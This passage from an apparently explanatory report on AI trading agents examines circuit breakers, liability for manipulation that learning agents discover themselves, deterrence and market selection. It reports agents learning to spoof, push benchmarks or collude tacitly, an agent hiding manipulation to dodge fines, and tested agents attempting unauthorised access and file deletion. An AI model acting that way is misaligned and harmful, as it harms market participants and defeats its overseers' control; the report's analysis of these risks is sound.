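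In the EU, exchanges set their own circuit-breaker thresholds. In April 2025, ESMA sent the European Commission draft rules that would make exchanges' methods more consistent and specify what exchanges must disclose, according to Markets Media's *ESMA delivers rules on single volume cap, SIs, circuit breakers*.

A halt gives people time to find out why prices are falling, and gives buyers time to arrive. In the Flash Crash of 2010, share-index futures began to recover after a pause of only five seconds. But a halt also prevents traders from selling when they need to, such as a fund that must raise cash by the afternoon. If the fund's manager expects a halt, it makes sense to sell before the index reaches the threshold that triggers it, and those sales push the index closer to the threshold. An agent that had learned how markets behave near a threshold would have the same reason to sell early.

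China's circuit breaker of January 2016 suggests that traders can rush to sell before a halt. It stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January shares fell 5% within a quarter of an hour of opening. When trading resumed, the loss reached 7% within a couple of minutes, and the market closed. The regulator suspended the system after four trading days. Prices were already falling for other reasons, so the halts may not have caused the rush to sell, but the narrow gap between the two thresholds gave traders good reason to sell quickly.

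### Guardrails for AI agents

In *Agents of change*, a speech given in June as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) suggested that the Bank could use its simulations with AI agents to explore whether markets need similar guardrails for AI, such as a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading when faulty models cause a meltdown. The Bank could also explore whether agents' objective functions could include public policy goals. Breeden raised these as research questions and did not propose a specific rule.

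Circuit breakers already apply to AI agents, since they depend only on prices. A guardrail aimed at agents could act before prices had fallen so far, for instance by stopping every agent built on a faulty model. To do this, an exchange or regulator would need to know which orders came from that model. RTS 6 requires a firm to trace its own orders to an algorithm, but the exchange or regulator would need this information from every firm at once. Stopping many agents together is also dangerous. If they were supplying much of the market's liquidity, their bids would disappear just when other traders needed to sell.

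Breeden also argued that having a human approve every action an agent takes is unlikely to be realistic. Someone who spent ten seconds on each order could approve 2,340 in a full trading day, while Knight's router made that many trades in less than two seconds. People can still set the limits, approve exceptions and decide when to restart a system. Breeden thought more sophisticated rules for governance and accountability may be needed, but did not describe them.

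### Harm from ordinary orders

Pre-trade controls catch orders that are too large, too frequent or badly priced, but an agent can do a lot of harm without sending such orders. In the earlier benchmark example, the agent bought 1,000 shares at $10.50 to raise the average price on which its contract depended. Suppose a price band forces it to pay less than $10.50, so it pays $10.40. The order would then pass every check in the broker's table. The agent overpays by $400, but the average rises by eight cents and its contract gains $800, so it still makes $400.

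The round trip that exploited uneven market impact was nine purchases of 100 shares and one sale of 900, all well within the limits. A spoofer's orders can also be of normal size and price. Upper limits on order size are even less able to catch collusion, because the colluding agents in Dou and colleagues' simulations earned more by trading less.

Limits can still reduce the harm. In the example based on Hall's hypothetical agent Flo, selling 10,000 borrowed shares pushed the price from $9.60 to $9.50 and forced a fund to sell. A limit of 5,000 shares would have left the price at $9.55, and the fund would have kept its shares. But two agents at different firms, each selling 5,000 shares, could still have pushed the price to $9.50 without either firm's controls blocking an order.

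The Market Access Rule also requires controls designed to ensure compliance with all regulatory requirements. The text in Nasdaq's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* defines these to include all the securities laws that apply to market access. But a filter that checks one order at a time can't detect an order's purpose. Byrd's spoofing detector worked on sequences of 20 actions, and other traders will have responded to some of those actions before the sequence is complete.

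Firms therefore look for manipulation mostly after the event. RTS 6 requires them to monitor all their orders and trades automatically and to produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if the process involves manual work. The EU updated its official indicators of manipulation in 2026 to account for algorithmic trading, according to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on disclosures and trading under MAR published in OJ*. The FCA's review found that some UK firms had not invested enough in surveillance to keep up with their trading, and that some had no formal procedure for investigating alerts. Even a prompt alert arrives after the agent has traded, so the remaining remedy is to investigate and, if the law allows, hold somebody responsible.

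## Who is liable when nobody intended the misconduct

A trading agent can't pay a fine or go to prison, so when its orders break the law, the authorities have to hold a person or a firm responsible. That could be the agent's owner, the manager in charge, the broker that passed on its orders or the company that supplied the model. But much of the law on manipulation depends on intent, and the people behind a learned strategy may have intended only to make money.

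Two earlier examples show how much this matters. In one, an agent paid $10.50 for $10.00 shares to raise a benchmark on which its owner's contract depended. In the other, two agents each bought fewer shares than they would have in competition, which raised both their profits. Suppose that all three agents learned these strategies by themselves, that the two in the second example belong to different firms, and that nobody at any of the firms knew about them.

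### What a US case has to prove

Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 is the main US ban on securities fraud, including manipulation. The SEC must prove a manipulative act and scienter, which the Supreme Court described in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) as an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Carelessness isn't enough, but lower courts generally accept recklessness, which roughly means ignoring a danger so obvious that the person must have been aware of it.

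The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives, can also bring some manipulation cases based on recklessness. Under its older charge of price manipulation, the agency must prove that the price was artificial and that the trader specifically intended to make it so.

Manipulation is easy to identify when a trader spreads lies or secretly trades with itself. Courts disagree about whether trading can be manipulative when every order is real. In *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt* (2001), a federal appeals court held that manipulation requires deceiving the market, for example with false information, and that ordinary short selling did not qualify. In *Markowski v. SEC* (2001), another appeals court upheld sanctions on brokers who had propped up a share price with real bids and trades, because their purpose made the trading illegal. A third court took a similar view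 in *Set Capital v. Credit Suisse* (2021).

The benchmark agent is a difficult case under either approach. If the law requires deception, the owner can answer that the agent bought real shares and paid for them. If a bad purpose is enough for liability, somebody must still have had that purpose.

A trader who tries to influence a benchmark can still win in court. The CFTC accused the trading firm DRW of placing bids to raise the daily settlement price of an interest-rate contract it held. In 2018 a judge ruled for DRW, finding that it had made genuine bids at prices it considered good value and that the CFTC had not proved the settlement prices artificial. That defence wouldn't cover an agent that pays $10.50 for a $10.00 share, but the CFTC would still have to prove somebody's intent.

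### A program written to order

Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, was the first person convicted under the US ban on spoofing, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017). The ban, which Congress passed in 2010, defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. Judge Ripple set out the evidence in detail in the appeal ruling, *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017).

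Coscia paid a programmer to write two trading programs. In one round of copper trading, he wanted to sell five contracts slightly above the market price. His software placed large buy orders at rising prices just below his offer, which made demand look strong, and the five contracts sold. It then offered 184 contracts to push the price down while it bought five back one tick (the smallest possible price change) lower. The round took about two-thirds of a second. The software repeated this pattern tens of thousands of times over ten weeks in 2011 and earned him $1.4 million.

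Some of the prosecutors' evidence that Coscia never wanted the large orders to trade was statistical. On one exchange, he traded on 0.5% of his 24,814 large orders and about 52% of his 6,782 small orders. The exchange's compliance director testified that most traders place orders of roughly one size and have one cancellation rate.

The other evidence came from how the software was made. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy". It cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or as soon as part of a large order traded or the small order was complete. When regulators asked why only the large orders had these cancellation conditions, Coscia answered that "that's just how it was programmed".

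The jury convicted Coscia on every count, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The appeals court upheld the verdict and explained how spoofing differs from ordinary cancellation. Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge* summarises the court as saying that an honest trader cancels because of something that happens after placing the order, while a spoofer never intends the order to be filled.

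### When nobody wrote the strategy

An agent could learn the same pattern by trial and error, as Byrd's Q-learning agent learned to spoof in a simulated market. The exchange's records could look just like Coscia's, but there would be no programmer to testify, no request for a decoy and no written conditions for cancelling. An investigator might find only a table or network that assigns a high value to cancelling whenever a large order is about to trade.

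Replaying the agent's decisions could provide good evidence that it reliably cancels orders at those moments, but liability for spoofing depends on what a person intended. A company is usually responsible for what its employees intend at work, but software is not an employee, and the law does not recognise it as having a mind of its own.

Singapore's highest court faced a related question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract dispute over cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer had known and intended. That test suits programs that follow fixed rules, as these did, but the designer of a learning agent may have known nothing about the strategy it would learn.

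Proving recklessness is more promising than proving intent. A firm that ignored months of surveillance alerts would struggle to claim ignorance. A firm that rewarded an agent for the value of its benchmark-linked contracts might struggle too, now that researchers have published experiments in which agents with that reward manipulate the benchmark. In that case, the objective function would be evidence that the people who chose it were reckless.

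Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI’s Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) summarises lawyers' advice that firms document what the users of a trading tool intend and audit its trading regularly. The advice is sensible, but intent-based law gives firms a reason not to audit. If an audit finds spoofing and the firm keeps the agent running, the firm's knowledge could prove scienter. A firm that never audits is safer unless a court decides that failing to audit was itself reckless.

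### Rules about effects

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation depends less on intent. It bans trades and orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and those that hold a price at an artificial level. A trader can escape liability by showing that it had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the regulator accepts. The regulation also bans any behaviour that manipulates the calculation of a benchmark. The UK kept these rules when it left the EU. Its Court of Appeal had already ruled in 2010, under earlier rules, that the regulator could prove market abuse without showing that the firm intended to mislead anyone.

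The firm that owns the benchmark agent would probably be liable under these rules, because the agent overpaid, moved the benchmark and had no reason for the purchase apart from the contract. The lack of a plan would not protect the firm. Individual employees are more likely to escape liability, because the EU rules extend a firm's liability to people who took part in the decision to trade, and here nobody did. Criminal prosecutions in Europe also generally require a guilty state of mind.

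It is much harder to hold anyone liable for the timid agents. Every order they placed was real, and a trader who knows that a share is worth $10.12 has no general duty to keep buying until the price gets there. A regulator could argue that the price of $10.06 was artificial because competing agents would have pushed it to $10.08. But to prove this, the regulator would have to know what each agent knew and how the market would have responded to larger orders. Dou and colleagues could calculate the competitive price only because they had built the market.

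### Collusion without an agreement

When competitors hold back from competing, the case normally falls under antitrust law, which generally requires an agreement. In the US, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel behaviour without an agreement does not violate Section 1. EU law also covers "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination, but the EU's Court of Justice held in *Wood Pulp* (1993) that parallel pricing proves such a practice only if there is no other plausible explanation.

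Using software does not excuse people who have agreed to collude. In 2015 a poster seller pleaded guilty in the US to fixing prices with competitors under an agreement carried out with pricing algorithms. The timid agents' owners made no agreement. Agents that use a price-trigger strategy only respond to past prices, which antitrust law lets any trader do, and agents that over-prune don't respond to each other at all.

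Misconduct by language-model agents that message each other, like the sellers in Agrawal and colleagues' experiment, would be easier to prosecute because the messages are a record of communication. Courts would still have to decide whether an agent can make an agreement on its owner's behalf when the owner never asked for one. In the US, antitrust law may also not apply, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007) that securities regulation can displace it where the two conflict.

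| Law | Agent that learned to move a benchmark | Agents that learned to trade timidly |
|---|---|---|
| US manipulation law | Liable only if somebody intended it or was reckless, and courts disagree about whether real trades are enough | Probably no liability, since the orders deceive nobody |
| EU and UK market abuse rules | The firm is probably liable | Probably no liability, unless a regulator can show that the price was artificial |
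| Antitrust law | No liability for collusion, since the agent acted alone | No liability without an agreement or concerted practice |

Goldstein argues that regulators may have to change their approach to collusion because they rely on evidence of communication or intent, and algorithms can collude without either. The argument is stronger for agents that punish each other's aggressive trading than for those that over-prune, because penalizing the latter would mean fining a firm whose agent learned badly and traded too little. An authority could instead ask firms to run Tran and Yu's test for whether their agents punish rivals, and to retrain any that do.

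### The deterrence sum

The difficulty of proving misconduct matters even to firms that never end up in court, because it lowers the penalty they can expect. Suppose misconduct gains a firm $2 million and the authorities catch it one time in ten. The expected penalty is then a tenth of the sanction, so it exceeds the gain only if the sanction is above $20 million. That total includes any profit the firm has to hand back, so if it must return the $2 million, the fine itself has to exceed $18 million.

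This assumes that the authorities win every case they detect. If they can prove intent in only a quarter of those cases, the firm pays one time in 40, and the sanction must exceed $80 million:

| Misconduct detected | Cases proved after detection | Sanction needed to outweigh a $2 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | $20 million |
| 10% | 25% | $80 million |
| 10% | 80% | $25 million |
| 40% | 80% | $6.25 million |

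A human trader may fear prison as well as a fine. Coscia went to prison over a gain of $1.4 million. When nobody intended the misconduct, prison is unlikely, so almost all the deterrence has to come from financial penalties. EU countries must set the maximum fine for a firm that manipulates a market to at least €15 million or 15% of its annual turnover. If an authority punishes one case in ten, a €15 million fine has an expected cost of €1.5 million, which wouldn't deter a firm from a gain of €2 million. Deterring that gain would take a fine of more than €20 million, and 15% of turnover exceeds that amount only for firms with annual turnover above about €133 million. Countries can set higher limits, and the FCA's fines have no fixed maximum.

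The sum leaves out legal costs, lost clients and the risk of losing a licence, which for a large firm could easily exceed the fine. Detection rates are also unknown, because nobody can count the cases that went unnoticed. Benchmark manipulation may be especially hard to notice because, as Shearer and Rauterberg found, its victims can be people outside the market.

Better surveillance would reduce the sanction needed to deter misconduct. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reports that agencies are using AI to monitor exposures and communication. Monitoring exposures could reveal a firm's benchmark contracts, but monitoring communication won't catch agents that collude without communicating.

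#### From the sanction to the reward

The same calculation affects which goal a firm gives its agent. With a sanction of $12 million and a one-in-ten chance of paying it, the benchmark strategy still earns the firm $800,000 on average, so a firm that cares only about money would leave its agent unchanged. With a sanction of $30 million, the strategy loses $1 million on average. The firm would be willing to pay up to $1 million to eliminate the strategy, for example by removing the contract from the reward and testing the agent again.

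If the law punishes only intentional misconduct, the expected penalty for a strategy that the agent learned and the firm did not notice is close to zero, however large the maximum fine. The firm then has little financial reason to change the agent's reward.

Subtracting the expected fine from the agent's reward would be a mistake, because when a penalty depends on detection, the agent could raise its score by hiding the manipulation. The threat of a fine works better on the people who choose the agent's goal than on the agent itself.

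However, the people who choose the agent's goal may not pay the fine. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit gains from the $2 million now, while shareholders pay the fine years later. Making managers personally answerable would give them a reason to care about the fine.

### Whether the law needs to change

The strongest case for reform comes from *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, by the lawyers Alessio Azzutti and Wolf-Georg Ringe and the computer scientist H. Siegfried Stiehl. They consider agents that discover manipulation or tacit collusion without being told to. Market abuse law rests on intent and causation, they argue, and both concepts can fail when nobody can fully understand or predict the software. They acknowledge that most trading systems still combine people and machines.

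*AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* proposes replacing the scienter-based test with a new legal definition of manipulation. The EU's non-criminal rules already do this in part, so the proposal would most affect criminal cases and countries that follow the US approach.

Causation is less of an obstacle than Azzutti and his co-authors suggest, at least for the benchmark agent. Anyone with the exchange's records can recalculate the average price without the agent's purchase and find that the average falls from $10.10 to $10.00. It is much harder to trace why the agent made the purchase, or to calculate how a whole market would have behaved if two agents had traded more aggressively.

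Hall replies that managers are already answerable. UK regulators hold trading managers to conduct rules, and those managers must make sure their algorithms comply. Hall does not excuse managers when a complex model behaves differently from their simplified account of it, because they chose to use it instead of a simpler one.

Hall's reply is convincing for the UK, where the main test is the effect of the trading. It is only partly right for the US. The SEC can punish a firm for poor controls without proving intent, as it did with Knight Capital. But a firm with reasonable controls could still escape liability if its agent found a way around them, because the SEC would then have to show scienter to prove manipulation.

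#### Conduct, gatekeepers and smaller penalties

Barr and co-authors, writing on manipulation by trading agents, propose reforms that would define manipulation by conduct and rely less on finding a guilty mind. Such a definition might, for instance, cover a firm that trades at a loss while a benchmark is being set and holds contracts that gain more than the trades lose. The benchmark agent would meet this definition even if nobody had planned the purchase.

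They would also make brokers gatekeepers, responsible for stopping their clients' manipulation. Brokers already check clients' orders for size and credit, and they may see patterns before any regulator does. But the benchmark agent's broker might see only an expensive purchase of 1,000 shares, because the contract could be with another bank. An agent that spreads its orders across several brokers would be even harder for any of them to recognise. To do this job properly, brokers would need to see more of their clients' positions, which clients would be reluctant to reveal.

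They also propose an impact assessment, which would require a firm to examine how its agent could affect the market. A useful assessment of the benchmark agent would compare its orders in a simulated market with and without the contract. Firms that prefer not to look would then have to investigate before they could claim ignorance.

Barr and co-authors propose combining lower burdens of proof with lower penalties. A smaller penalty can deter just as well if the authorities win more often. The proposal also partly answers the main objection to strict liability (liability without proof of fault).

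The objection to strict liability is that it would deter honest traders. Honest market makers cancel most of their orders, and a pension fund that buys shares near the close of trading can move the closing price without meaning to. Suppose 1,000 agents trade while a benchmark is being set, and ten of them manipulate it. Suppose also that a test based only on conduct flags nine of the ten manipulators and 2% of the honest agents. About 20 of the 29 agents flagged, or more than two-thirds, would be innocent.

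With a sanction of $20 million, each honest firm would face an expected penalty of $400,000, and many would stop trading at those times. That would leave fewer trades in the benchmark and make it easier to manipulate. With a sanction of $2.5 million, a manipulator's expected penalty would be $2.25 million, still more than the $2 million gain, while an honest firm's would fall to $50,000. That is still a real cost, so honest traders would also need a defence, such as "legitimate reasons" in EU law.

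The numbers depend heavily on the quality of the test. If it caught only one manipulator in ten, the sanction would have to return to $20 million, and honest firms would be no better off than before. Lower penalties are therefore safe only if weaker requirements for proof, or better surveillance, lead to many more successful cases.

Firms could also respond to strict liability by avoiding learning agents altogether, even where the agents would narrow spreads or reduce a pension fund's costs. Some caution may be worth losing these benefits, because people have little experience with such agents.

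### The position in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no US, EU or UK authority appears to have publicly punished a firm for manipulation that a learning agent discovered by itself. Recent cases still concern strategies that people chose. In *United States v. Smith*, a case against three former JPMorgan traders, a federal appeals court held on 20 August 2025 that spoofing counts as fraud, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The White Collar Appeal Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*.

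In July 2025 India's securities regulator accused the trading firm Jane Street of moving an index of bank shares to profit from much larger positions in options. Jane Street denied this and described its trading as arbitrage. The dispute shows how differently two sides can interpret real trades even when people designed the strategy.

US regulators have mostly applied existing law to AI. CFTC staff reminded firms in December 2024 that their obligations stay the same whatever technology they use. According to Ropes & Gray, the CFTC has since set up an Innovation Task Force, and the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has spoken about the risk of technological abuse in markets. Neither development changes what the authorities must prove.

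In Europe, ESMA's February briefing likewise relies on existing rules. The FCA said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI, and pointed to existing rules that make senior managers accountable for their part of a firm.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities in 24 countries and jurisdictions, published the final version of its 12 recommended practices for AI on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists them:

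| Area | Practices |
|---|---|
| Governing the whole firm | Strategic direction and oversight; governance and accountability; AI risk management; organisational adaptability |
| Managing each use of AI | Risk assessment; technology selection; data governance; explainability and transparency; performance management; human oversight |
| Managing outside threats and suppliers | Cyber and ICT security; third-party risk management |

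The accountability practice in the FSB's June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), calls for firms to establish who is responsible for AI and its risks. This would help an investigator find the manager in charge of the benchmark agent, but it doesn't settle whether that manager or the firm has broken the law. The practices are voluntary, and the draft says that adopting them does not release a firm from its legal duties. It also advises firms to choose more explainable AI where feasible, or to compensate for a lack of explainability with other controls.

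Responses to the draft differed on how far such guidance should go. The Global Financial Markets Association, an industry body, broadly agreed with the draft's account of benefits and risks but asked that the practices not be turned into prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026). Finance Watch, a campaign group, objected in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that AI is by nature at odds with accountability, responsibility and transparency.

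The practices may still affect liability indirectly. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) predicts that they will influence supervisors. Courts could also come to treat them as a description of what a careful firm does. The final report describes tests at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete files. As more such findings become public, a firm that deploys an agent without testing it will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the misconduct.

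## How competition decides which strategies survive

A firm that gives its agent a restrained goal competes with firms that don't. If restraint costs money, the restrained firm has less profit to reinvest and a weaker record to show investors, so its share of the market shrinks even if nobody objects to its strategy. Economists call this market selection.

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that profitable methods can spread through an industry even if no firm understands why its own method works. Profitable firms survive and attract imitators, while loss-making firms close. Because selection depends on realised profit, it favours firms that profit through luck as much as those that profit through skill. In 1953 Milton Friedman used a similar argument to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit, and also applied it to speculators. He reasoned that speculators who destabilise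 prices must on average buy high and sell low, so they lose money.

Agents can make money while pushing the price away from the share's value, as the planning agents that created a bubble in Dou and colleagues' simulation did. The trend-followers lost money, so selection should eventually remove them unless new ones keep arriving.

### A gap of one percentage point

Suppose two funds start with equal capital and reinvest everything they earn. One takes every profitable trade and earns 8% a year. The other earns 7% because it declines some of those trades, such as the ones that depend on misleading other people. After t years, the restrained fund's share of their joint wealth is

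1.07^t / (1.07^t + 1.08^t)

After 30 years, each $100 has grown to $761 in the restrained fund and $1,006 in its rival, so the restrained fund holds 43% of their combined money. Its share would take about 118 years to fall to a quarter. The share falls faster when restraint costs more. Byrd's guided agents earned about two-thirds less than the agent that spoofed freely. A fund that gave up that much of an 8% return would hold only 18% after 30 years.

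Investors who chase performance speed this up. Suppose that at the end of each year they move 5% of the restrained fund's money to its rival:

| Years | Restrained fund's share, reinvestment only | Restrained fund's share, with 5% moving each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 28% |
| 20 | 45% | 16% |
| 30 | 43% | 9% |

This assumes that investors can tell which fund is better. If the yearly difference between the two returns has a standard deviation of five percentage points, the restrained fund has the higher return in 42% of years. If investors move 5% of the losing fund's money to the winner every year, the restrained fund would then hold, on average, roughly 40% of the two funds' combined money after 30 years. Chasing performance therefore shrinks the restrained fund much more when the difference in returns is steady.

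Hall saw competition replace people with machines in the fastest trading. Early in Hall's career, traders raced to react to economic news such as the US employment figures. Machines became better at it, and Hall says no sensible person now expects to make a reliable profit that way. Capital moves to whoever performs best, and the people who lose it leave the market.

A high return can also come with a loss that hasn't happened yet. If the 8% fund loses 30% in one of the 30 years, the restrained fund ends up with 54% of the two funds' combined wealth. But investors chasing performance would have moved most of their money into the 8% fund before the loss.

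### When a rule removes the disadvantage

A cost that every fund pays equally does not by itself help the restrained fund. If a tax took one percentage point from both returns, the restrained fund would earn 6% and the other fund 7%, and the restrained fund's share of the wealth would shrink slightly faster than before. To help, the cost has to fall on the trades that the restrained fund declines. If a rule stops everyone from making those trades, both funds earn 7% and the restrained fund keeps its half of the wealth.

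A penalty has the same effect if it lowers the rival's return by an average of at least one percentage point a year. With an average penalty of two points, the rival earns 6% and the restrained fund holds 57% after 30 years. Some firms therefore have a reason to support rules that restrict their own trading. A firm that would lose investors by giving up these trades alone can stay competitive if its rivals must give them up too.

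The rule has to cover all the important competitors. If it applies only to firms in one country, investors can move their money to an 8% fund somewhere else. Much of the cost of complying is also the same for firms of any size. A surveillance system that costs $1 million a year takes 1% from a fund of $100 million but 0.01% from a fund of $10 billion. A rule meant to protect restrained firms could therefore drive small firms out of the market.

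### What selection favours

By Friedman's argument, traders with mistaken beliefs should lose their money to traders with accurate ones. De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann showed in 1991 that this need not happen, because a mistaken trader may take more risk and earn more as a result.

Suppose shares return five percentage points more than cash on average, with a standard deviation of 20%. Two investors dislike risk equally, but only one of them knows how variable shares are, and puts 42% of its wealth into them. The other thinks the variance is half its true value and puts in 83%. An investor with a fraction f in shares grows faster than cash by approximately

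f × average extra return − f² × variance / 2

This gives growth of 1.7% a year for the well-informed investor and 2.8% for the mistaken one. If they start with equal wealth, the mistaken investor typically holds 58% of their combined wealth after 30 years. But an investor who thought the variance was less than a fifth of its true value would borrow so much that their wealth would grow more slowly than the well-informed investor's.

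The mistaken investor becomes richer while taking a risk it would reject if it understood it. An agent trained on unusually calm data could make the same mistake and attract money for years. De Long and colleagues assumed in this model that the mistaken traders do not affect prices. In their earlier model, from 1990, the mistaken traders do affect prices. Their unpredictable buying and selling makes the asset riskier, which discourages better-informed traders from betting against them and can raise the mistaken traders' own returns.

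Alvaro Sandroni in 2000 and Lawrence Blume and David Easley in 2006 found conditions under which traders with more accurate beliefs do win. The most important is that markets are complete, meaning that traders can bet on every possible future event. For example, two agents start with equal wealth and bet against each other repeatedly on coin tosses. Agent A correctly believes that heads has a 50% chance, while agent B believes the chance is 60%. Each divides its wealth between heads and tails in proportion to its beliefs. A's wealth relative to B's is multiplied by 0.5/0.6 after heads and by 0.5/0.4 after tails. One head and one tail together raise A's relative wealth by about 4%, so after 50 of each, A has 7.7 times as much money as B.

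The result also depends on how much the agents spend. If A spends 5% of its wealth after each toss and B spends only 2%, B's lower spending outweighs A's greater accuracy, and B ends up with nearly all the wealth. Fees have the same effect, so a fund with good forecasts and high fees can lose to one with worse forecasts and low fees. Blume and Easley also show that accurate traders may not win when markets are incomplete, as real markets are. None of these results suggests that selection favours strategies that are good for other people.

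### Which strategies traders settle on

Selection through wealth can take decades, but traders can also switch as soon as another strategy looks more profitable. Wellman's research group uses empirical game-theoretic analysis to study where this switching ends. They choose a set of strategies, then simulate a market many times for each combination they test to estimate the average profits. They then search the results for an equilibrium.

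Suppose there are four traders, each of whom can either read the order book or ignore it, and the simulations give these average profits:

| Traders who read the book | Profit of each reader | Profit of each trader who ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50 |
| 1 | 60 | 51 |
| 2 | 55 | 52 |
| 3 | 49 | 53 |
| 4 | 44 | – |

The traders settle on two readers because no trader gains by switching. If a reader stopped reading, its profit would fall from 55 to 51, and if a third trader started reading, its profit would fall from 52 to 49. If a spoofer then reduces every reader's profit by 5, each of the two readers earns 50 but could earn 51 by ignoring the book, so one of them stops. The remaining reader earns 55 and has no reason to stop. Wang and Wellman's spoofing experiments, described earlier, used this method and produced the same pattern.

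In 2017 Elaine Wah, Mason Wright and Wellman applied the method to market making. They compared the equilibria of a simulated market with and without a market maker, letting the other traders adjust their bidding to its presence. The market maker usually increased the total gains from trading, but sometimes its profit exceeded this increase, leaving the other traders worse off. These traders were most likely to benefit in thinly traded markets, and competition between market makers helped them by narrowing the spread.

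The method has practical limits. With 28 traders and eight strategies, there are about 6.7 million combinations, so researchers shrink the game, for instance by letting four players represent all 28 traders, which leaves 330 combinations. An equilibrium also covers only the strategies the researchers thought to include. Shearer and Rauterberg partly overcame this second limit in their benchmark experiments by using reinforcement learning to generate new strategies.

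### How agents become alike

When one strategy clearly earns more than the others, competition makes traders more alike. They buy the same data, use the same models and adopt the same risk limits. Each choice may be sensible for the firm that makes it, but together these choices can cause many firms to sell at once.

#### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a US hedge fund whose partners included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics. It mostly bet that the prices of similar assets would move closer together. These bets were profitable, but the gains were small, so the fund borrowed heavily. It began 1998 with more than $25 of assets for every dollar of its own capital.

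LTCM's success attracted imitators. Hall, a physicist with no financial experience, started trading in the mid-1990s and thinks a bank probably offered the job because of the rush to copy LTCM's methods. As more money goes into the same trade, the profit on each dollar shrinks, so a fund has to borrow more to maintain its returns, which makes it more vulnerable to price changes.

Suppose a fund has $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets. If the assets lose 1% of their value, the fund loses $1 billion, or a quarter of its capital. To get back to $25 of assets for each dollar of capital, it has to sell $24 billion of assets, leaving $75 billion. The sale pushes prices down further, and every fund with similar holdings then has to sell too.

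Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998, and investors everywhere sold risky assets. LTCM had bet that certain prices would converge, but they moved apart, and its imitators were selling the same assets. By late September the fund had lost most of its capital, and 14 banks put in about $3.6 billion in a rescue that the Federal Reserve coordinated. Hall notes that LTCM's value-at-risk calculations left out data from earlier periods of high volatility such as 1987.

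#### The flash crash of May 2010

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows how shared limits can have this effect within minutes. According to a joint report by SEC and CFTC staff, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 share-index futures worth about $4.1 billion that afternoon. Its execution algorithm was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts, but they keep their inventories small, so they soon sold them again, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts and increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, which made the algorithm sell faster. Its target was 9% of volume, so if 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, it aims to sell 1,800. If traders pass the same contracts around until volume reaches 60,000,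 the target rises to 5,400, although no new buyer has arrived. The algorithm finished in about 20 minutes, while a sale of the same size earlier that year had taken the company more than five hours.

Many firms had set their systems to pause after an unusually large price move. That was prudent for each firm, but so many paused together that some shares briefly traded for a cent. The futures exchange CME disputed the SEC and CFTC staff's explanation, objecting that the company's sale was only a small part of the day's trading. US prosecutors later alleged that Navinder Sarao's spoofing had contributed to the crash. Under any of these explanations, the fall was worse because many traders withdrew at once.

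#### Efficient but brittle markets

In a 2024 speech, Hall drew on these episodes to predict how trading by neural networks would develop. In this scenario, a network such as Hall's hypothetical value trader, Val, performs well during a long calm period, attracts capital and drives out less accurate human traders, which makes prices more accurate. But firms gradually agree on the best way to build such a network, and then no one has a financial reason to invest in a different design.

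The market then loses the variety of views that human limitations used to provide. People overlook different things and disagree, so some are usually willing to buy when others sell. Hall draws a comparison with the work of the ecologist Robert Ulanowicz, who measured how natural ecosystems balance efficiency against the reserves that let them absorb shocks. Ecosystems cluster around a middle range between the two, and one that is too efficient has too little in reserve.

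Better software might provide both efficiency and resilience, but Hall doubts it, partly because neural networks can be fragile. In one experiment, researchers changed a picture of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference, and a network then classified it with great confidence as a gibbon. Hall asks whether a tiny change in prices could likewise turn a buy signal into a sell signal. If all firms used similar networks, they might make this mistake at once.

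Hall presents this as an intuition and also gives the case against it. Networks that use different data, settings and time horizons could be as diverse as the people they replace, and new models may well increase diversity before they reduce it. The analogy with ecosystems is also loose, because a central bank can rescue a market and ecosystems have no equivalent.

Experiments with language models give only weak support for the idea that AI agents follow each other. Left to their own judgement, the models in the Federal Reserve experiments mentioned earlier copied other traders less than people did. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recounts that when the models were told to maximise profit, they began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable, although they still missed most of these opportunities. They also followed it more often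 when it was not profitable. The paper argues that using a variety of models would not prevent this behaviour, since it is a reaction to other traders.

### A model of automated wealth management

Agents can sell together because they share models or because they share rules, and the two causes need different remedies. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (30 October 2026), Kohli tried to separate them in a simulation of AI agents that manage ordinary people's savings.

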